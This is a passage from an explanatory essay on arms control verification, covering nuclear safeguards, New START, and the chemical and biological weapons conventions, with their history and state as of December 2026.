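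Politics matters more in explaining why agreements end. The theory holds political conditions constant, and the zones have changed much less than relations between the powers. In *What Does the Future of Arms Control Hold?* (2026), Albertson, who took part in the New START negotiations, describes 25 years in which the treaties on missile defence, intermediate-range missiles and conventional forces eroded before New START itself expired. None of these treaties covered a technology in the dead zone. Albertson's explanation is that Washington and Moscow rarely wanted the same thing at the same time.

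### Why uncertainty can help

Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that rivals are more likely to sign agreements when political upheaval in one country, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest, leaves the other unsure what to expect. This differs from the usual view that uncertainty makes cooperation harder.

An invented example shows why this might be true. A government can choose an informal understanding, a treaty with light monitoring or a treaty with intrusive inspections. If its rival is sincere, these are worth 5, 4.5 and 3.5 points respectively, because monitoring is burdensome. If the rival means to cheat, they are worth −10, −4 and −1. Having no arrangement is worth 0.

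| Chance that the rival is sincere | Informal understanding | Light monitoring | Intrusive inspection | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.3 | Informal understanding |
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 | Light monitoring |
| 40% | −4.0 | −0.6 | 0.8 | Intrusive inspection |
| 10% | −8.5 | −3.2 | −0.6 | No agreement |

A government that was nearly sure of its rival's good faith begins to want a written agreement when its confidence drops to 80 per cent. Vaynman calls this hedging. A government that was nearly sure of its rival's bad faith becomes willing to try a treaty when it sees a 40 per cent chance of sincerity, but only with strict inspections. Vaynman calls this risking. It does not require trust, since the government still thinks its rival will probably cheat.

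The INF Treaty is the main example of states taking a risk to cooperate. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers argued in a meeting with him about whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to do so. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles after the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses of 1986. Neither side knew what to expect from the other, but they signed the treaty three months later.

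In the doctoral thesis behind the book, Vaynman (2014) used statistics to study agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. She found that leadership change and unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other causes. The effect cannot be very large in absolute terms, because governments change often and the book counts only about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. Upheaval can also destroy agreements, as when the United States left the Iran deal in 2018 after a change of president.

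Doubt about Gorbachev gave the Americans a reason to try again after the INF talks broke down in 1983. Technology does not explain the timing of the treaty, since the missiles were much the same in 1987, but a sensor at the factory gate made strict inspection safe enough for both sides.

### Why airline audits are safe

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to carry little risk when civilian firms own the sites, few other secrets are nearby and much about the country is already public. They do not discuss airlines or the post, but both meet these conditions. An enemy that obtained ICAO's complete 2015 audit of Thailand would have learned a lot about the country's aviation regulator but hardly anything about its air force. Postal services need even less information from each other, mainly the weight of the mail and what they owe for it.

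Violations are also easier to detect in aviation, because an airline serving a foreign city has to fly its aircraft there, where local officials can inspect them. A government may resent an audit because a poor result can embarrass it and cost its airlines money, but the result does not help anyone bomb the country.

The Chicago Convention also exempts military aircraft, so ICAO's auditors do not need to enter air bases. But checking compliance can still expose military secrets when military activity affects civil flights, as the jamming of satellite navigation does. Russia could not fully answer the complaints against it without telling other governments where its jammers are and what they can do, which may be one reason it sent ICAO no information.

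## Why did nuclear agreements work for decades, and why are they now weakening?

Nuclear agreements have lasted longer than the incentives to cheat would suggest. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons have chosen not to, and Washington and Moscow limited their long-range forces for most of the 50 years after 1972. In both cases, governments kept their own nuclear plants or missiles and let others count them. The first American plan for controlling atomic energy would have gone much further.

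### International ownership, 1946

Early in 1946 a US State Department committee asked five consultants how to bring atomic energy under international control. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied the main idea. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they proposed an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly in most of the important areas of atomic energy. It would have owned the plants and materials needed to make bombs.

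The consultants preferred ownership because they had concluded that agreements relying only on "inspection and similar police-like methods" offered no prospect of security (quoted in Acton, *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*). An inspector at a national enrichment plant has to work out what the government intends to do with the uranium. But if only an international authority may enrich uranium, any national plant is a violation, whatever its purpose.

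The elder statesman Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June, keeping most of it but adding penalties. A state that broke the agreement would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban nuclear weapons and only then discuss how to enforce the ban. He also refused to give up the veto.

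The order of control and disarmament mattered because the United States had bombs and the Soviet Union did not. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to submit to international control while the United States still had its weapons. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to give up its weapons with no way to check what the Soviet Union was doing.

A compromise on the veto would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Soviet documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved a proposal for international inspection in November 1946, but within the Security Council, where he had a veto. He had also started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Americans worried about Soviet troops in Europe and considered no concessions on the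 overall plan. The UN's atomic commission adopted the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council, and it went no further.

### The bargain of 1968

In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share nuclear materials and technology with other countries for peaceful use, and proposed what became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency would inspect national programmes instead of owning them. Acton points out that the 1946 consultants had asked whether inspection could physically prevent a government from making a bomb, but had overlooked that fear of exposure might deter it.

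The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made inspection part of a wider bargain. It recognises the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards (accounting, inspections and monitoring) on all its nuclear activities. In return, members promise each other the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology, and all promise to work in good faith towards disarmament.

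Inspectors can check compliance with the promise not to build weapons down to a few kilograms of material, but the promise to disarm sets no numerical targets or deadline. Acton quotes an American official of the time who called the disarmament promise "an essentially hortatory statement" that "presents no problems".

### Counting uranium and plutonium

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the variety that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to a few per cent, while a practical warhead needs at least 80 per cent. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a state has to separate it from the spent fuel by a chemical process called reprocessing.

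Outside a reactor, the quantity of each of these materials stays the same, so inspectors can keep accounts of them. Suppose an enrichment plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 700 kilograms of uranium-235. It produces 12 tonnes of reactor fuel at 4 per cent uranium-235 (480 kilograms) and 88 tonnes of waste at 0.25 per cent (220 kilograms). If inspectors find only 430 kilograms in the fuel, the operator has to explain where the other 50 went.

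The agency measures nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. One significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Some experts think that even a beginner could make a bomb with less.

Nuclear material accounts are never exact. At a reprocessing plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent comes to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. In most countries inspectors can also check only a sample of the declared material. They can show that a government has probably not diverted any, but they cannot prove it, and they cannot stop a government that decides to divert material. Whether safeguards deter diversion depends on how other governments respond when inspectors report signs of it.

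For two decades the agency mainly checked what governments declared. The system's designers had apparently assumed that nobody could hide something as large as a plant for making bomb material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that countries can choose to adopt. Those that do must report much more, including activities that involve no nuclear material, and let inspectors visit places outside their declared nuclear sites at short notice. The agency then tries to establish that each country has no undeclared material. By 2014, according to Acton, 118 of the treaty's 184 members without nuclear weapons had the protocol in force, and the agency had reached that conclusion for 65 of them.

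The system also depends on the scarcity of enriched uranium and plutonium, without which a state cannot build a bomb, however good its design. Acton counted 71 states, plus Taiwan, with significant nuclear activities in the mid-2010s, but only 15 that operated enrichment or reprocessing plants. He estimated that developing enrichment on a useful scale would cost at least a few hundred million dollars. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on a small number of sites, most of which reveal little about the host's other military secrets.

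### Counting missiles and warheads

American and Russian officials applied the same idea to finished weapons in New START. Each country gave the other a database of its long-range missiles, launchers and heavy bombers, with a location and serial number for every missile and bomber. Both countries updated their databases in full every six months and reported most changes within five days. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory, so that American satellites could watch for it. Neither side could interfere with the other's satellites.

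The U.S. Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, written before the Senate approved New START, explains how an American inspection of a Russian missile base would work. The Russians would tell the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors would pick one missile and count. The Russians could cover the warheads to hide their design, but not their number. If they said an object on the missile was not a warhead, the Americans could check it with a radiation detector. Each country could carry out up to ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at sites that held only non-deployed ones.

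The table gives the chance that inspectors who examine ten missiles a year find at least one with undeclared warheads, assuming that they choose missiles at random from a large force and always recognise a violation.

| Share of missiles with extra warheads | After 10 inspections | After 30 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% |

Russia could probably have hidden a few extra warheads for years but would have struggled to hide a large number. Detection was somewhat harder because submarines and mobile launchers could be away from base during an inspection. A single wrong count might also have been a mistake rather than evidence of cheating.

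The United States considered a treaty verifiable if it could detect a militarily significant breach in time to respond, and never expected to catch every violation, according to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. If Russia had 400 missiles and put three extra warheads on 1 per cent of them, it would have added 12 warheads to a permitted total of 1,550. Doing so on 10 per cent would have added only 120. James Miller, a Pentagon official, told Congress that American submarines at sea and bombers on alert "would be unaffected by even large-scale cheating", according to The Washington Times (2010).

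Large arsenals therefore made imperfect inspection acceptable. If each country had been allowed only ten warheads, 12 hidden ones would have more than doubled one side's force. This suggests that deep cuts would have required much stricter verification than New START provided.

Russia also had little to gain by cheating. The Senate committee thought that Russia would very likely have reduced its forces anyway for lack of money, and that it mainly wanted to stop the United States from keeping a much larger force. This made the treaty easier to keep, but it also meant that the treaty changed less. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) gives the last figures the two governments declared before or soon after the data exchange broke down. In September 2022 Russia had 540 deployed missiles and bombers, far below the limit of 700, but 1,549 warheads, one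 below the limit. The cap on warheads may therefore have restrained Russia, but the cap on missiles and bombers hardly did.

The negotiators left out much that would have been difficult to count. They counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20, and did not limit warheads in storage. They also gave up the permanent monitoring that had begun under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty at Russia's missile factory in Votkinsk. Russia had objected that the United States no longer had a similar plant for Russians to monitor.

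Both governments used the inspection rights they had. Together they could conduct 36 inspections a year, or 324 in the nine full years before the pandemic halted them. By February 2023 they had conducted 328 and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

### Why are there only nine nuclear-armed states?

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises; India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined it; and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) therefore calls the record impressive by historical standards. But Kennedy's forecast is weak evidence of what would have happened without the treaty. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, which gave him a reason to stress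 the danger. Many countries that could have built a bomb also never seriously wanted one, so they gave up little by joining.

Alliances explain some of the restraint. West Germany and Japan had American protection, so they had less need for nuclear weapons of their own. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme after the United States withdrew a division of troops in 1971, then shelved it when the United States called the alliance into question. Yet Britain and France built nuclear weapons despite being American allies, and neutral Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s without an American guarantee.

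South Korea and Taiwan also came under superpower pressure, and the United States shut down Taiwan's programme in 1988. Acton writes that creating the regime depended on the two superpowers' willingness to strong-arm reluctant allies. Such pressure worked best on governments that relied on a superpower for their defence, and it failed with Pakistan and North Korea. Both countries were poor and still built nuclear weapons, which is the best evidence against the idea that cost explains restraint.

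The treaty provided evidence of violations, which these other causes could not. The agency's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement in the 1990s, and Iran in 2005, before either had a nuclear weapon. Other governments then knew whom to press and had a legal reason to do so. They did not stop North Korea, which shows that the usefulness of the warning depended on how they responded. The treaty's own effect is impossible to isolate, but it probably made alliances and pressure more effective.

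### Is the treaty a cartel?

On a harsher reading, the NPT is collusion by powerful states, and it lasted because the two strongest enforced it together. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on very little in 1968, but both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They imposed strict inspections on everyone else and made vague promises in return.

The 2026 review conference gave critics fresh evidence. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five recognised nuclear powers, despite their disputes, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. According to the United Nations account, the references removed or weakened included those to a successor to New START, no first use of nuclear weapons and the expansion of arsenals.

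However, a country without nuclear weapons also benefits when its neighbours have none, and the treaty provides inspectors to confirm this. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, according to NTI's *The End of New START*, though the end of the Cold War and separate American–Russian treaties account for most of this decline. The treaty is probably both a cartel and a service to its weaker members. Its unfairness still causes practical problems. Acton reports that many non-aligned countries resist stronger safeguards because the nuclear powers have not disarmed, so the vague 1968 promise to disarm has made it harder to strengthen the more precise promise to accept safeguards.

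### The breakdown, to December 2026

New START's inspections stopped during the pandemic, and political disputes prevented them from resuming. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its sites from inspection, arguing that Western travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. The following February, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, blaming American support for Ukraine, and the United States withheld its own data in return.

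In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the main limits for another year after the treaty ended. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government let the treaty expire without replying formally. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. By Jervis's standard this is not a regime, because the restraint lasts only while it suits both sides, and neither has any right to verify the other's compliance.

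The NPT conference, which met in New York from 27 April to 22 May, failed because the United States and Iran disagreed over a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States wanted it in the final document. Iran refused, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president did not put the draft to a decision, so no single country had to take the blame. The two previous conferences failed over other disputes. In 2015 the United States rejected a plan for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied.

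Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, argues that the failure to agree on a conference document matters because treaties draw their strength from members' continued willingness to invest in them. He calls it misguided to play down the failure on the grounds that inspectors can work without such a document. The 1985 conference supports his view. Israel had bombed a safeguarded Iraqi reactor four years earlier, and nuclear arsenals were near their peak, but the United States and the Soviet Union still cooperated to get an agreed document. In 2026 the nuclear powers could still unite to resist disarmament but no longer to enforce non-proliferation, and Russia even pressed for the removal of a paragraph on North Korea's weapons.

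Iran is the more serious failure, because the accounting of its nuclear material has stopped. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day. Israel began bombing Iran on the morning of the planned inspection, and the United States later joined. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency's admission that it still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

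Just before the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, the IAEA estimated that the country had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. This contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where it is. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the board's November meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Inspectors need an unbroken record to account for the material, so the longer the gap lasts, the harder it becomes to show that Iran has not moved some of it to a place they have never seen.

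Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling and note that the IAEA sees no technical reason for inspectors to stay away. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. I think both sides have a point, because Iran is obliged to admit inspectors and may have something to hide, but a second round of attacks hit its nuclear sites in the war that began on 28 February 2026, and a list of what survived would help anyone planning a third. Other governments may also notice that two nuclear-armed states bombed a country that had accepted inspection.

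The Shenzhen declaration of 19 November has done nothing to restore limits or inspections. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, and only the last concerns nuclear weapons. In Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball observes that China, Russia and the United States, together with Britain and France, said more about disarmament in 2022, and that the five have held regular nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results. The declaration's statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" repeats one that Reagan and Gorbachev made in 1985. They signed a treaty two years later, but their negotiators were already at work in 1985, whereas no negotiations are under way in December 2026.

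### What changed in technology and what changed in politics

Verification technology explains little of this weakening. Uranium is as easy to weigh as it was in 1968, and satellite images of missile silos are better than ever. New START's inspectors still knew how to do their job when Russia stopped admitting them.

Technology has made the NPT somewhat harder to verify. Gas centrifuges can enrich uranium in much smaller plants than older methods could, and Acton considers finding a secret centrifuge plant the IAEA's biggest technical challenge. Secret laser enrichment plants might be even harder to find if they are smaller and use less energy than centrifuge plants, as the company behind a commercial laser plant licensed in the United States in 2012 had promised. But Iran's missing uranium came from plants that inspectors had known about and visited for years.

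The political changes are larger. Russia's war in Ukraine ended the inspections, and the United States let the limits lapse without answering Russia's offer. The Federation of American Scientists says that cuts at the State Department and other agencies have left the United States less able to carry out a new agreement, even if relations improve.

China's build-up is partly a change in hardware, but it causes trouble mainly through what governments conclude from it. NTI gives the American estimate of China's stockpile as a little over 600 warheads, nearly three times as many as in 2020, with a projected 1,000 by 2030. When only two arsenals mattered, equal limits were an obvious place to settle. With three, some American officials want to be able to deter Russia and China together, and that aim cannot be extended to everyone. Call the three arsenals a, b and c, and suppose that each country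 insists on at least as many warheads as the other two combined:

a ≥ b + c, b ≥ a + c, c ≥ a + b

Adding these up gives a + b + c ≥ 2(a + b + c), which is true only if no country has any warheads. Countries that want only enough weapons to retaliate don't face this problem, because a rival's extra warheads matter to them only if those warheads threaten the survival of their retaliatory force.

China objects that the United States and Russia should cut first because they have far more nuclear weapons. Equal limits at New START's level would let China expand its arsenal, while limits in proportion to today's forces would make its inferiority permanent. China also has more to fear from inspectors, because a country with fewer missiles loses more of its security when a rival learns where some of them are.

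Another treaty between Washington and Moscow is still possible. Trump said in January 2026 that he would do a deal with Russia without China. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the New START talks, argued before the Senate that keeping the old limits for a while would give the United States time to prepare for China without also facing a rapid Russian build-up. Russia could add warheads quickly because it has active production lines and spare room on its missiles. Gottemoeller sees China's arsenal as a reason to keep limits on the American and Russian ones, but the US government has so far taken it as a reason to ask for a treaty that China refuses to discuss.

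## Why are chemical weapons inspected when biological weapons are not?

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate in The Hague with about 500 staff, while the Biological Weapons Convention has a support office of four people in Geneva. In most other respects the two treaties are alike. Each bans a whole class of weapon, for great powers as well as small ones, and each concerns materials that factories, hospitals and universities use every day. Most countries belong to both.

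Both the chemical and biological weapons treaties ban toxins (poisons that living things produce) as weapons. The chemical treaty also lists ricin and saxitoxin, so a government that makes more than tiny amounts of either for research has to declare the laboratory and let inspectors in. But no international inspector has a routine right to visit a laboratory that grows anthrax bacteria.

### From a list of chemicals to a factory visit

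The chemical convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in 1997. It defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so any toxic chemical counts unless someone holds it for a permitted use, in a type and quantity that suit that use. This definition covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet, but inspectors can't observe what a chemical is intended for. The treaty therefore also sorts known chemicals into three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them.

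| Category | Civilian use | States declare production above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Almost none | Tiny research amounts; each state may hold at most 1 tonne in all | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2 | Some | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Ten times those amounts |
| Schedule 3 | Large | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
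| Other organic chemicals | Very large | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 for some kinds | 200 tonnes a year |

Each government collects figures from its companies and declares them once a year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). If a company's plant makes 40 tonnes a year of a Schedule 3 chemical, the government has to declare the plant, but it is not subject to routine inspections, as it would be at 250 tonnes.

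The OPCW chooses which plants to visit, partly at random, and usually gives two to five days' notice. Inspectors compare the plant's equipment and records with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. Before the pandemic, they made about 240 industrial inspections a year among nearly 5,000 eligible sites. That is about one visit per site every twenty years on average, though they visited riskier sites more often.

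Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. But the rules on managed access let the accused state limit what inspectors see. It may cover equipment, put away papers and restrict chemical analysis to whether a listed substance is present. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to any violation. Up to 108 hours can pass between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site.

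In 1984 the United States proposed inspecting chemical sites anywhere and at any time, but it backed away for the same reason it had backed away from inspecting missile factories.

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that asks for one is openly accusing another of cheating, may have to reveal what its spies know, and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

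### What the inspectors destroyed and what they missed

Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, most of it Russian and American. OPCW inspectors verified the destruction. The United States finished destroying its stock in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. UNIDIR's *Background document prepared by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* confirms that no declared weapons remained by August 2025. The OPCW's budget is a little over 80 million euros a year, while the United States spent tens of billions of dollars on destroying its own stock.

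Syria is the worst failure. In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to join the convention and give up its weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes, and foreign ships had removed all of it by June 2014, during a civil war.

The declaration was incomplete. In April 2017 sarin killed about 90 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government. Russia vetoed an extension of the investigation. Members of the convention voted in 2018 to let the OPCW name culprits itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. *The situation in the Middle East* (UN Security Council, 2025), the record of a March meeting, reports that OPCW experts had raised 26 problems with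 the declaration over 11 years. Nineteen were still unresolved, and they involved potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions.

The OPCW noticed that Syria's figures were inconsistent but could not find what was missing, and Russia protected Syria from any penalty worse than losing its vote in the organisation. The deadlock ended only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In June 2025 the UN Security Council heard that OPCW teams had visited Syria twice and that the new authorities were cooperating. The OPCW's director-general has said there may be more than 100 sites to examine, compared with the few dozen that Assad's government declared.

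Russia's record is also in dispute. In September 2017 it announced that it had destroyed its declared stockpile. The following March, someone used a Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies responsibility. The OPCW confirmed what the substance was, but its inspection system was designed around production measured in tonnes and had little chance of finding such a small amount beforehand.

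### A ban with four staff

The biological convention, the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapon, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) lists 189 parties. Egypt and Syria have signed but not ratified, and Israel has done neither.

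A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 2022 Russia complained to the Council about laboratories in Ukraine that had American support, but only China voted with it.

Since 1987 members have also exchanged yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures, but nobody checks whether they are true. The forms cover high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks of disease, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. *BWC confidence building measures* notes that the declarations are not legally binding, that no more than half the members submitted one in any year before 2021, and that nobody has the job of analysing them. More members now take part. According to the support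 unit, the most to submit in one year is 113, or about 60 per cent, and 108 had already done so in 2025 by 12 September.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet government was one of three that held the official copies of the biological convention. Soon after signing it, the Soviet leadership greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian drug enterprise. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

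In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth and raised the matter in 1980, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no way to inspect the site. From 1987 the Soviet Union took part in the exchange of declarations while continuing its biological weapons programme.

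Foreign governments learned most of what they knew from people such as Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute and defected to Britain in 1989. British and American teams visited four sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that was hard to justify for civilian use, but their hosts denied any weapons work. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the agreement broke down within a few years because Russia would not open its military laboratories.

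Both sides in the later argument over inspection could cite this history. The 1991 visits showed that trained people learn a good deal by walking through a plant. But the teams knew where to go because of a defector, and what they saw still fell short of proof.

### The protocol of 2001

In the early 1990s government experts reviewed 21 possible ways of checking compliance and concluded that some, used together, would help. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. Members would have declared their most relevant laboratories and plants, a new organisation would have made short visits to some of them, and any member could have asked for an investigation of a suspected breach. Progress was slow. In a draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), even the word "verification" in the protocol's name was still in square brackets, which mark text that negotiators have not agreed.

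By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a compromise text of about 210 pages. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it and said that no redrafting would help. The United States had three main objections:

- The protocol would not catch cheats, who could work in small sites that they never declared.
- Visits would expose secrets of American defence research and of drug companies.
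- Other countries would use the agreement to attack Western export controls.

Supporters replied that no inspection system catches everyone, and that a cheat would at least have to lie in a formal declaration and risk someone noticing. They also pointed out that managed access would protect secrets, and that American negotiators had asked for some of the limits that weakened the visits. The last point is fair, but in making it supporters conceded that the visits were weak.

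In September 2001 The New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects. One of them, which the United States had left out of its yearly declaration, tested whether a small production plant would attract attention. That project lent some support to the first objection and showed that the second was about real secrets. Critics thought that some of the secret work came close to breaking the treaty, which gave them another reason to want inspectors.

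At a conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks never resumed. CBW Events (2025), which reports on the convention's meetings, observes that the group could have continued if it had not needed consensus. But a protocol without the United States would have left out the world's largest biotechnology industry. The forum that negotiated the chemical convention also worked by consensus, so that rule alone cannot explain why the chemical talks succeeded and the biological talks failed.

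### The working group, to December 2026

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention did not take up verification again until 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* gives several reasons for their return to the issue, including COVID-19, the chemical attacks in Syria and advances that made biological weapons easier to develop. The group reserved ten of its 60 planned meeting days for compliance and verification.

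By early December 2026 the BWC Working Group had adopted no recommendations. Its last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December. By the end of the August session, members had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This figure overstates their progress, because none of the agreed text counts unless members accept the whole report, and the text still not agreed includes the oldest disputes.

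The hardest of these is about trade. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a split between states that want easier access to biological materials and technology and states that want to keep the right to refuse exports. Iran and Russia have raised the most objections to the report as a whole. The BWC's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that members also could not agree on a programme of work or on rules of procedure, and a meeting planned for three days finished on the first. CBW Events reports that about a dozen delegations spoke there and none explicitly supported the Russian position.

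Even complete success in December would not create inspectors. Under the chair's text in BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which delegates have since revised, members would do the following:

- start another working group, to develop verification measures that might be legally binding;
- set up one body to review new science and another to help members with peaceful biology;
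- enlarge the support unit from four people to seven.

The new working group would report to a review conference due in about 2032, so verification could hardly begin before then. The Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference warned in August that if members cannot agree, "the whole process risks imploding".

The American position has shifted, though it is hard to say how far. In September 2025 President Trump promised the UN General Assembly "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* was sceptical, after more than two decades of American opposition to verification. In August 2026 the American delegation was still questioning the words "legally-binding", but it also held an event with Germany on AI tools for the convention. The programme,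 published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, offered much less than a verification system, with some practical uses promised soon and others put off until the models were more mature and more data was available.

Some people who follow these talks think the convention has worked better than its reputation suggests. CBW Events points out that biological weapons did not become widespread, though many had feared they would, and gives the convention much of the credit. The convention may deserve some, since a government that wants such weapons now has to hide them from its own scientists and allies as well as its enemies. But many governments probably never wanted them.

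### Small quantities, living material and quick clean-up

Vaynman and Volpe code chemical and biological technology alike, so something narrower than distinguishability or integration must explain why only one treaty has inspectors.

One possible reason is that small stocks are harder to find. Armies needed chemical weapons in bulk, which is why the declared stocks came to 72,304 tonnes. A biological stock could do comparable harm at a small fraction of the weight, and it would need no large depot. The chemical convention's record supports this explanation, because its inspectors did well against stocks of thousands of tonnes and badly against whatever Syria kept back. Biological inspectors would have to look for small stocks from the start.

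The kind of bookkeeping that nuclear inspectors rely on also fails for living material. Chemical inspectors can roughly compare what a plant buys with what it makes. Microbes multiply, so inspectors can't infer much from the amount in a freezer about how much a laboratory could have a few weeks later. UN inspectors in Iraq partly got round this by checking imports of the nutrients used to grow microbes. Early in 1995 they noticed that Iraq could not account for many tonnes of them. In July, some weeks before Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents. But a victorious coalition had imposed these inspections on Iraq, with greater powers than any treaty would give.

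The third difficulty is that evidence can disappear quickly. Many chemical weapons leave traces on equipment and in soil, whereas drug plants routinely sterilise their equipment between batches. The 108 hours that can pass before a challenge inspection would therefore hinder a biological inspector more than a chemical one. Some biological evidence does last. In 1998 American scientists found anthrax DNA in tissue that doctors in Sverdlovsk had saved from victims of the 1979 outbreak.

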